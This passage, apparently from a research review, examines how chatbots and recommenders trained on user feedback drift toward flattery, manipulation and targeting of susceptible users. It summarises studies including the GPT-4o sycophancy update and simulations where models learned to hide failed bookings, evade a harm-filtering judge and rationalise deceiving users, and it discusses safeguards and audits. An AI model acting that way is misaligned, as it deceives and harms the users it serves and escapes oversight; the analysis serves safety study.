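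*Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (2022) adds that a user's earlier rewards can affect how likely they are to leave. In that case, it makes sense to experiment mainly on people whose recent chats went well.

### How an early error confirms itself

Noise could lead the charity to use pressure for seven rounds even though information starts out better. Suppose the charity first tests information and pressure in 200 conversations each. About 12% of the time, information's donation rate in the test will be 8% or less by chance. A greedy system would then switch to pressure, and it would not switch back because pressure's donation rate would rise as group 1 left.

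A few random tests may not correct the mistake in time. An epsilon-greedy system with ε = 0.1 would use the information strategy in only about 28 conversations over the seven rounds. By the end, even a perfect test would show that pressure is best, because the people whose responses would have shown otherwise have left. A larger operator is safer because, with 100,000 users per round, the same system would use the information strategy in about 5,000 conversations in the first round and could correct its estimate before many people left.

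*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) simulated a classifier whose users left in proportion to its errors. The classifier initially served two equally large groups about equally well. Random fluctuations left slightly less data from one group, so retraining favoured the other. After 500 rounds, there was almost no data from the disfavoured group.

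They also analysed a system that gives everyone the average of what its users want. If half want −1 and half want 1, everyone gets 0, which treats both groups alike. But if users are sensitive enough to errors, any small surplus on one side moves the average towards that side and drives away users on the other.

New users can have the same effect as departing ones. *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (2018) models satisfied users who attract others with similar tastes. A UCB algorithm may never earn a reward from the best option, because early luck can attract people who prefer a different one.

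Treating groups equally in each round doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that decisions that seem fair each time can make the imbalance worse, unless they equalise whatever causes people to leave. For the charity, the cause is probably annoyance, which donation rates don't measure.

### Stable points and optimal points

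Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of systems that learn from data they have influenced. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. Let θ be a model's settings and D(θ) the data that results from using them. The theory distinguishes between two kinds of settings:

θ_stable = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ_stable)  
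θ_optimal = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ)

At a stable point, retraining on the latest data does not change the system. To find an optimal point, the developer must compare how each candidate performs on the data it would itself produce.

An example with invented numbers, based on one in the paper, shows the difference. A website forecasts how likely two equally large groups of users are to watch a film, and its forecasts affect how prominently it displays the film. If it forecast 50% for everyone, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would watch. For every 10 percentage points that a group's forecast is above or below 50%, the share who actually watch rises or falls by 2.5 points. The table shows the first group; the second group's results are the mirror image.

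| Model | Forecast | Share who watch | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable point | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal point | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

Retraining raises the forecast from 70% to 75%, then 76.3%, and eventually 76.7%, where forecast and outcome agree. Yet the error is lowest when the website forecasts 90%, even though only 80% then watch. The exaggerated forecast makes people's behaviour more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A forecast that is "optimal" for the system's score is therefore not necessarily better for users.

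Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how strongly the data responds to changes in the model, γ how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the error can change. If the data responds more strongly than this, retraining can jump back and forth forever. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal settings are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the error can vary with the data. When influence is weak, ordinary retraining therefore comes close to the optimum. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that the two can otherwise be far apart, and give methods for finding the optimum directly in certain cases.

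*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there can also be several stable points. The charity has two similar states. If it uses information and keeps everyone, it collects 10.8 donations per round. If it uses pressure until only group 2 is left, it collects 3.6. In both, a test on the current users would support the current strategy. The comparison isn't exact, because the theory assumes that the same settings always produce the same data, while the charity can't get its old users back by returning to information.

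### Systems that can change what people want

In performative prediction, the measure of success stays fixed while the data changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) also lets the person's standards change. It adds the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the usual reinforcement learning model. The system's actions can alter this state, which determines how the person rates those actions.

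In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him start wanting to. The first one earns a reward of −100, and each later one earns 100. From the third step onwards, a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them scores higher by converting him. The original Bob would object and the new Bob would approve, so the designer has to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding.

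| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can lock in views that the person would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people to develop further, and can still reward unwanted influence |
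| The person at each moment, with any influence on their development forbidden | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| The person at the next step only | Can still reward influence that works immediately |
| One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the right version |
| Every version, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

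Recommender systems that maximise total clicks resemble the first row, as does the charity's reward for each donation. Standard training on people's comparisons of finished replies is closer to the second row. The paper's examples are small and artificial, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

### Whether a short horizon removes the incentive

Changing users usually pays off later, so a system that values only the current round may have no reason to do it. In Bob's case, a system that looked only one step ahead would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues agree that a short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps or pays off slowly. But a system with a short horizon also ignores delayed costs. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks today and erodes trust afterwards. The charity's chatbot has the same problem. After seven rounds of pressure, it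 would choose more pressure if it looked one round ahead, but information if it looked two rounds ahead.

Selection between systems can also favour long-term effects that no single system optimises for. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this in simulation. Each learner played a game against its own past choices. Cooperating lowered the current round's reward by half a point and raised the next round's by one point. The learners optimised only the current round's reward, and they almost never cooperated when each trained separately.

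The researchers then added an evolutionary step that regularly replaced the lowest-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the highest-scoring 20%. In large populations, the learners now often cooperated, because those that had happened to cooperate earlier had higher scores at selection and were copied.

Cooperation sometimes persisted without selection. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last choice, so its estimate of the value of cooperating came mostly from rounds when it was already benefiting from earlier cooperation.

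An operator could create the same effect by testing each prompt on its own pool of users. If the charity tested an information prompt and a pressure prompt on separate pools of 100 users, the information prompt would have the higher donation rate at first. After ten rounds, the pressure prompt's rate would be 11.0%, compared with 10.8% for the information prompt. Selecting by donation rate would then favour the pressure prompt because it had driven people away, even though each score covered only one round. The information prompt would still win on total donations, with 10.8 compared with 5.3 for the pressure prompt.

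Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between environments, so that none benefits from the changes it has caused. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game, but it didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender. Selection among 20 simulated recommenders made predictions more accurate, but also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically ended up as a single type. The researchers assumed that recommendations change users, so the experiment tests whether selection amplifies such changes, not whether they happen in reality.

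The charity example suggests one reason moving learners may not be enough. If the two prompts shared a pool of users and each was used with a random half of them in every round, pressure would get no special credit for driving people away. But group 1 would still shrink by about 5% per round, and after 14 rounds pressure would be the best strategy for everyone left.

### Evidence from simulated and real users

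*SimUSER* (2025) tested preference change on 50 simulated users, each played by a language model. When a recommender showed them only action and horror films, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different ones lower, particularly after more than 20 pages. The paper calls for further validation, and the language model may just be imitating known human behaviour.

Field experiments provide better evidence that a system's influence can outlast its use. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative, though it had no detectable effect on which party they supported. Switching it off had no comparable opposite effect. The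 algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

A second field experiment shows how a system can prolong a temporary change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a short campaign that a platform ran to promote social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from this behaviour, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. An early error could persist in the same way.

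For chatbots, the strongest evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

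People tired of the warm versions but grew more attached to them. In the first session, they rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Compared with users of the cold versions, they reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended and 5.8 points more intention to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

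The same strategy therefore produced both fatigue and a change in preferences. An optimiser's data would show the warm versions losing their appeal if it relied on ratings, but might show growing demand if it relied on return visits. A brief test would miss much of this. In a separate experiment with 1,506 people, a single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on the desire for AI companionship a month later.

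Kirk and colleagues kept each version fixed, so no optimiser was choosing between them. They also asked participants to come back every weekday, and 89% completed the study, so the results provide little evidence about who would have left otherwise.

Other long-term evidence is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who spent longer talking to ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, although these associations were small. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that this trial had no control group. The trial varied features such as voice or text and the kind of conversation (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025), but people largely chose how long to talk. Loneliness may therefore have led to longer use rather than the reverse.

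The effect of users leaving has the least direct evidence. The experiment on the Chai app showed that the choice of reward model affects how many users return after 30 days, but it did not show whether those who left would have responded differently from those who stayed. Nobody seems to have published measurements of this for a live chatbot.

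## Flattery, deception and the targeting of susceptible users

A system that learns its own way of talking can arrive at something like the charity's pressure strategy without anyone proposing it. Williams and colleagues give several reasons why people's feedback can reward harmful behaviour. People like to hear that they are right, they can't see everything the system did, and they usually give feedback before the consequences appear. Some users may also reward bad behaviour on purpose.

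A fundraising chatbot could benefit from any of these weaknesses. It would receive a reward of 1 for a donation even if it flattered the donor, claimed results that nobody in the chat can check, or won a gift that the donor regretted a week later.

### How people rate flattery

Researchers call a language model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that people reward this. In its live experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight exchanges. The researchers told one version to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other as unjustified.

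People who talked to the flattering version rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Afterwards, they were also 1.04 points more convinced that they had been in the right, on a 7-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. In another experiment, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined themselves in it and saw a single reply. They rated flattering replies higher by similar margins, and flattery affected their judgement more.

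The flattering version mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be why it made people less willing to make amends. Users didn't seem to notice the slant, since they called both versions objective or fair about equally often.

The main weakness of the live experiment is that the comparison version condemned the user, so some of the gap in ratings may reflect a dislike of being told off rather than a liking for flattery. A third version that weighed both sides would have shown how much an optimiser gains by flattering people. The experiment also measured only whether people said they would come back, not whether they did.

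Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues also tested how often 11 language models endorsed users' actions. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. In response to statements about harmful or irresponsible actions, they endorsed the action 47% of the time. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), the final version of the paper, reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and covers three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

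One limitation of these rates is that the researchers used only posts that readers had condemned, so any honest disagreement with the readers counts as flattery. Including posts that readers had excused would have shown whether the models also condemn people wrongly. In the test on harmful actions, the rate covers only replies that took a clear stance, typically about 1,400 out of some 6,500, although the researchers report the same pattern when they include the rest. The newest of the 11 models was GPT-5, and developers have released several generations since, so rates for current models may be quite different.

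Training on ratings like these can make a model flatter its users. If people prefer replies that agree with them, a reward model learns to score agreement highly, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains. The same survey distinguishes phrases such as "you're right that" from a subtler kind of flattery, in which the model builds a case for the user's view and leaves out the evidence against it. Searching only for flattering phrases would miss the subtler kind. It is less clear how much of the flattery in current models comes from this training, because the human writing they learned from also contains plenty of flattery.

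### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has tried training a chatbot on its users' approval. In the Meta AI app, users can mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict hearts. They combined it with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, trained on data from paid annotators.

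They then compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts per version. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Hearts are rare, so the larger increase amounts to about three more per 10,000 messages.

The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, the model began to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the reward model had presumably learned to associate hearts with goodbyes. The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals of harmful requests, because people rarely reward a refusal.

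Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that winning more hearts makes anyone stay, because people who already like a chatbot will both give hearts and come back. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts. But the researchers hadn't trained any of those versions for hearts, so this is only weak evidence of how reliable the scores are once a model is trained to raise them.

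Nie and colleagues at Meta found similar problems with thumbs up when they studied the company's chat characters. Users often skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs up scores long answers above questions. Users also tend to press it at the end of a chat, when pleasantries and flattery are common. The predictions depended too much on how happy the user already seemed before the latest reply. The researchers judged the predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

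*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several later behaviours instead of one reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour raises the reward and penalise it if it is unwelcome. The charity might predict cancelled donations as well as new ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of flattery in a live product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

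The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and gave it more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In an early assessment, the company said that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment isolating each change's effect on flattery, so the case doesn't show how much of it came from the ratings.

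OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good, but none specifically measured flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had pushed the model towards higher ratings, so a good result was hardly an independent check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

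By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch even if users liked the model in trials. It still described thumbs ratings as often useful and did not say it would stop training on them.

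### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams and colleagues had studied a more extreme version of the problem in November 2024. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and repeated the following round.

1. The model talked to simulated users.
2. A second language model rated each conversation from 1 to 10, as the user might have done.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
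4. They trained the model to write more replies like those in the top group and fewer like those in the bottom group.

They did this in four settings, which between them cover the weaknesses at the start of this section.

| Setting | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes a temptation, such as gambling or theft, and likes encouragement | To encourage the behaviour |
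| Booking a trip or event | The booking fails, which the user can't see, and the user dislikes hearing about errors | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or discourage the booking |
| Advice on an action | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, and enjoys it at first | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | The user reveals an opinion and likes agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

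Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

In these first experiments, every simulated user gave harmful replies good ratings, so it isn't surprising that training pushed the model towards them. But this wasn't guaranteed, because the original model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations, and the method explored only through random variation in the model's replies. Small differences between mostly harmless replies were enough to start the change.

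### Why a small minority can be enough

Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably don't want a chatbot to encourage it, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users gameable. Each user had a profile, and a gameable user's profile indicated that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

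The running example, with its invented donation rates, shows why the size of the group matters less than one might expect. Let q be the probability that a particular user belongs to group 2, given everything the system knows about that person. Pressure then earns more than information if

18% × q + 6% × (1 − q) > 6% × q + 12% × (1 − q)

which means q > 1/3. A contextual bandit that could identify group 2 with certainty would therefore pressure it, however small it was.

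With imperfect clues, the size of the group does matter:

q / (1 − q) = (share of group 2 / share of group 1) × how many times more common the clue is in group 2

If group 2 makes up 2% of users, a clue has to be about 25 times as common in group 2 as in group 1 to raise q to one third. A profile that describes someone as gullible could easily be that informative. A guess that is right 80% of the time in both groups raises q only from 2% to 7.5%, so the charity's chatbot would give everyone information. A small group of susceptible users is therefore safest when nothing in the conversation identifies them.

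Williams and colleagues also tested less obvious clues in populations where half of the users were gameable. In one version, the two kinds of user differed only in their favourite colour, red or blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users faster than before. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful. In another version, all users began with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Poor clues may therefore protect gameable users when they are a small minority, but when they are common, the model can also harm people who never rewarded the harmful behaviour.

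### What filtering and standard tests missed

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety-training examples into every round. This made little difference, even when such examples made up 75% of the data.

They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They gave the judge a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

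Filtering changed the kind of harm in the booking setting. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking without mentioning the error, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Users would eventually have discovered a false booking, but they might never find out why the chatbot had advised them not to travel. The judge often failed to flag this behaviour, although its input included the failed booking and it was instructed to treat hidden errors as deception.

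In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful because it learned from the borderline ones that remained. Such a filter limits which examples the model sees, but the ratings still favour the worst of those that pass.

Standard tests also missed much of the change. Williams and colleagues tested for toxic language and two kinds of flattery: changing an answer to suit the user's stated belief, and praising work more when the user likes it or wrote it. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before. When only 2% of the therapy users had been gameable, the model scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions contained none of the clues that triggered the harm. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the model much safer in therapy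 conversations.

Asking the model to write down its reasoning before it replied didn't prevent the harm either. The written reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive people for their own good. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

### What the simulation can establish

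No real users took part in these experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking system kept failing, and harmful actions led to pleasant experiences. A language model generated the gullible users' ratings of each reply, and real gullible people may rate replies quite differently.

Williams and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that repeatedly training and releasing such models would have been very costly and possibly unethical. They also wanted to show that the behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to measure how common it is, so they need only a small share of real users to reward harm in roughly the way they assumed. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on people's ratings taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. Those raters should have been harder to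 exploit than users, because a model normally knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

The point about a small minority is persuasive, as long as the system can recognise the people in it. Chatbots that remember past conversations will often have the information to do so. The researchers' remaining argument is weaker. They note that two well-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimise for user feedback, one of which was the Chai app. But nobody has shown that the training caused the behaviour in either case.

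There seems to be no published replication with real users. The Meta experiment with hearts is the closest successor, and it produced cheerfulness and farewells rather than anything like the therapy results. This is mildly reassuring, but Meta also rewarded helpfulness and safety, and it reported average scores, which could easily hide harm to 2% of users.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a different reward, based on which of two competing messages an audience chooses. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, said what they thought and picked one.

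The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the winning messages. The other also taught it to predict what the audience had thought of both the winning and losing messages. A model trained by the second method beat its original version in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the task. The table shows how often GPT-4o flagged problems in the trained model's messages.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
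|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, yet nine of the ten rates rose. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media reported in their summary is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter. The examples are often small inventions, such as a sales pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

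The audience probably did not reward deception in every case. With the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, the largest relative increase for that task, yet its pitches won almost exactly half of their comparisons. Some of the inaccuracy may come from the extra training itself. The increase is also small in absolute terms, from about 9 flagged pitches to about 15 across the 1,024 products tested.

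In one part of the study, real people compared pitches from Llama before and after training and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This shows that training on simulated customers can produce text that people prefer, but not that they preferred deception, because GPT-4o had flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. Even if all of those had won, they would account for only about 1.3 of the 6.2 points above an even split.

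### When the reward is a changed mind

Much of the evidence so far concerns rewards for approval. A reward for changing someone's mind may favour different behaviour, since agreeing with people gives them no reason to change their views.

The large human experiments mostly support this. In the 2025 political study by Hackenburg and colleagues, facts and evidence were more persuasive than storytelling and moral appeals. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, manipulative cues were not consistently associated with greater persuasion. An optimiser that followed only these average results would be unlikely to select manipulation.

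The optimiser might still choose inaccurate information, which accompanied the most persuasive combinations in the political study. The late rise of deceptive prompts in DebateQD is weaker evidence of this risk, because no humans judged those debates.

The human experiments also mostly compared strategies that researchers had written in advance, and a system that keeps refining its replies may find manipulative strategies that work better. The topics of the experiments matter too, because a system can offer many facts about a tax policy or a charity's work but fewer about whether someone was right to shout at their sister, where flattery has fewer factual arguments to compete with.

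Average results are least useful for judging targeting, because a strategy that does badly overall can still work best on a small group. Personalisation added little in the political study, but it was based on details such as age, party and ideology, which may not predict how a person reacts to guilt or flattery. A chatbot that had talked to the same people for months could have much more information about those reactions.

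## Limits on what may be optimised, and how to audit the result

The charity could let its chatbot keep learning and still try to stop it from pressuring the users who give in most easily. It could restrict the strategies, change the reward, slow down or check the updates, and audit the conversations afterwards. Each measure prevents some harm, but none is reliable alone.

### Restricting the strategies

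The simplest limit is to write the list of strategies in advance and remove the unacceptable ones. Athey and colleagues fixed their list of charities and tested it in pilots before the bandit ran on real participants. If the charity's reviewers remove pressure from the list, a bandit can't choose it, however much it would raise. Removing it lowers the donation rate of the best single strategy from 12% to 9% in the running example, which uses invented numbers and two groups of equal size.

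Screening works less well when a language model carries out the strategy, because reviewers approve the instruction rather than the conversations the model produces from it. An instruction to give facts would pass almost any review, yet in the 2025 political experiments it made one version of GPT-4o less accurate.

Unlike reinforcement learning, evolutionary search produces a list of prompts that reviewers can screen, but they have to screen every new one. Suppose the system writes ten prompts per generation, 1% of them use guilt and urgency, and reviewers catch nine in ten of those. Over 20 generations, there is an 18% chance that at least one gets through, and selection can then copy it. Some will be hard to catch. By the end of the DebateQD search, for example, none of the visible deceptive prompts openly told the model to lie.

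The charity could also withhold context, since a system that can't tell the groups apart can't pressure only group 2. But such a system will pressure everyone once group 2 exceeds a third of users, and a language model may infer who is gameable from the conversation.

### Penalties and limits in the reward

Instead of banning pressure, the charity could subtract a penalty from the reward each time the chatbot uses it. With a penalty of 0.05, pressure has to produce five extra donations per 100 conversations to offset the penalty. The table shows the results with equal groups.

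| Strategy | Average reward without the cost | Average reward with the cost | Reward in group 2 with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 9.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Story | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Pressure | 12.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |

With the penalty on pressure, information is again the best single strategy, tied with story. But a policy that chooses a strategy for each group will still use pressure on group 2, where pressure scores 13% after the penalty and story scores 9%. To prevent this, the penalty must exceed 9 percentage points, the difference between the 18% of group 2 who donate under pressure and the 9% who donate after a story.

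The penalty needed therefore depends on how accurately the system identifies people in group 2. If half of the people it singles out belong to that group, a penalty just above 0.03 is enough, but if 80% do, it must exceed 0.066. A penalty that worked when the chatbot was new could become too small as the chatbot learns more about its users, even if the users don't change.

The penalty also requires something that recognises pressure. Suppose a classifier flags half of the pressure conversations and, by mistake, 5% of the others. The effective cost is then

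cost × (share of pressure conversations flagged − share of other conversations flagged)

so the charity would need a cost above 0.09/0.45 = 0.20. Even that might not last, because the optimiser is rewarded for finding forms of pressure that the classifier misses. When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations, their booking model moved from false claims of success to a less obvious kind of deception.

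A fixed limit avoids having to decide how heavily to penalise each complaint. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes methods that require the learned policy to meet conditions on signals other than the reward. The charity could, for example, allow complaints in at most 1% of conversations. But if only 2% of users ever complained, half of their conversations could end in a complaint without breaking the limit. A separate limit for each group would prevent this, if the charity knew which groups to measure.

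### Rewards that wait for second thoughts

Williams and colleagues note that users often rate a chatbot before the consequences of its replies appear. The charity could instead write to donors after a week, offer refunds, and count only the donations they let it keep.

Suppose 5% of donors ask for a refund after information or a story, and 40% do so after pressure. If the groups are the same size, pressure's average falls from 12% to 7.2%, below the other two strategies at about 8.6%. In group 2, however, pressure still averages 10.8%, and story would do better only if more than 52.5% of the pressured donors in that group asked for a refund.

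Refunds also miss most of the people affected. With equal groups, 88% of pressured users don't donate, so they have nothing to reclaim, however unpleasant the conversation was. Some donors will regret a gift but be too embarrassed to ask for it back. A week after the conversation, the charity could instead ask a random sample of all users how they feel about it, though annoyed users may not reply. The chatbot shouldn't handle the refunds or the survey, because the system may learn to talk people out of complaining.

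Waiting doesn't solve the problem of changed preferences either. A person may sincerely approve of an influence that they would have rejected beforehand, as Bob does in the example by Carroll and colleagues.

### Conservative bandits

A *conservative bandit* keeps its total reward close to what an existing strategy, the baseline, would have earned. At every point it must satisfy

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × total reward the baseline would have earned

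where α is the share of reward that the operator is willing to risk. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) introduced the method for operators who need to maintain revenue while they explore. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends it to systems with context, with a company's current strategy as the baseline.

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes the usual procedure. The system identifies the strategy a UCB algorithm would choose and uses it if doing so would keep the system within the constraint. Otherwise it uses the baseline, which builds up a reserve for later experiments, as *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains.

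Suppose information is the charity's baseline strategy, with its original donation rate of 10.8%, and α is 0.1. Each information conversation adds 0.0108 donations to the reserve on average. A conversation with an untested strategy might earn nothing and use up 0.0972 of the reserve, so the system needs nine information conversations for each such trial. Once the system is confident that story's donation rate is at least 8%, each trial of story needs fewer than two information conversations on average.

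This protects the charity's income but does little for its users. With equal groups, pressure earns 12% and information 9%, so pressure easily satisfies the constraint and adds to the reserve more than four times as fast as information does. A conservative bandit would protect users only if the constraint covered something they cared about, such as the share who still considered the conversation fair a week later.

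The baseline can also go out of date. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) assumes that the baseline's average reward is known and constant. If the charity entered 10.8%, the constraint would require 9.72%. If the true rate then fell to 9.0%, even using information every time would eventually break the constraint. The system would run out of reserve and stop experimenting, so it would avoid pressure only by accident, because the charity's figure was wrong.

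The penalty used to limit over-optimisation by keeping a chatbot close to its starting model has a similar weakness. It limits how far the chatbot's behaviour changes but doesn't distinguish a better explanation from a more effective guilt trip.

### Human approval between rounds

The charity could freeze the policy after each round and release the new one only after someone has approved it. This is a strong safeguard for a bandit with three strategies and a few kinds of user, because a reviewer can read the whole policy in a small table and would notice if pressure went mainly to group 2.

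A newly trained language model has no such table, so reviewers have to rely on sample conversations and test scores. If the scores come from the same feedback the model was trained to increase, as some did for OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the reviewers' approval adds little. Approval also takes time, and the old policy stays in use meanwhile, even though its users may have changed.

### How many conversations an audit needs

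Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies in one in ten conversations with 2% of its users, and none with anyone else. If everyone chats equally often, 0.2% of all conversations are harmful. The chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none of them is

(1 − 0.002)ⁿ

An audit of 200 conversations has a 67% chance of finding no harmful ones, even though a million conversations would include 2,000. The table compares this chance with that for samples drawn from smaller groups.

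| Conversations sampled from | Share that are harmful | Chance that 200 contain none | Number needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.2% | 67% | About 1,500 |
| Users flagged by a clue that is right 80% of the time | 0.75% | 22% | About 400 |
| The affected 2% only | 10% | Almost zero | 29 |

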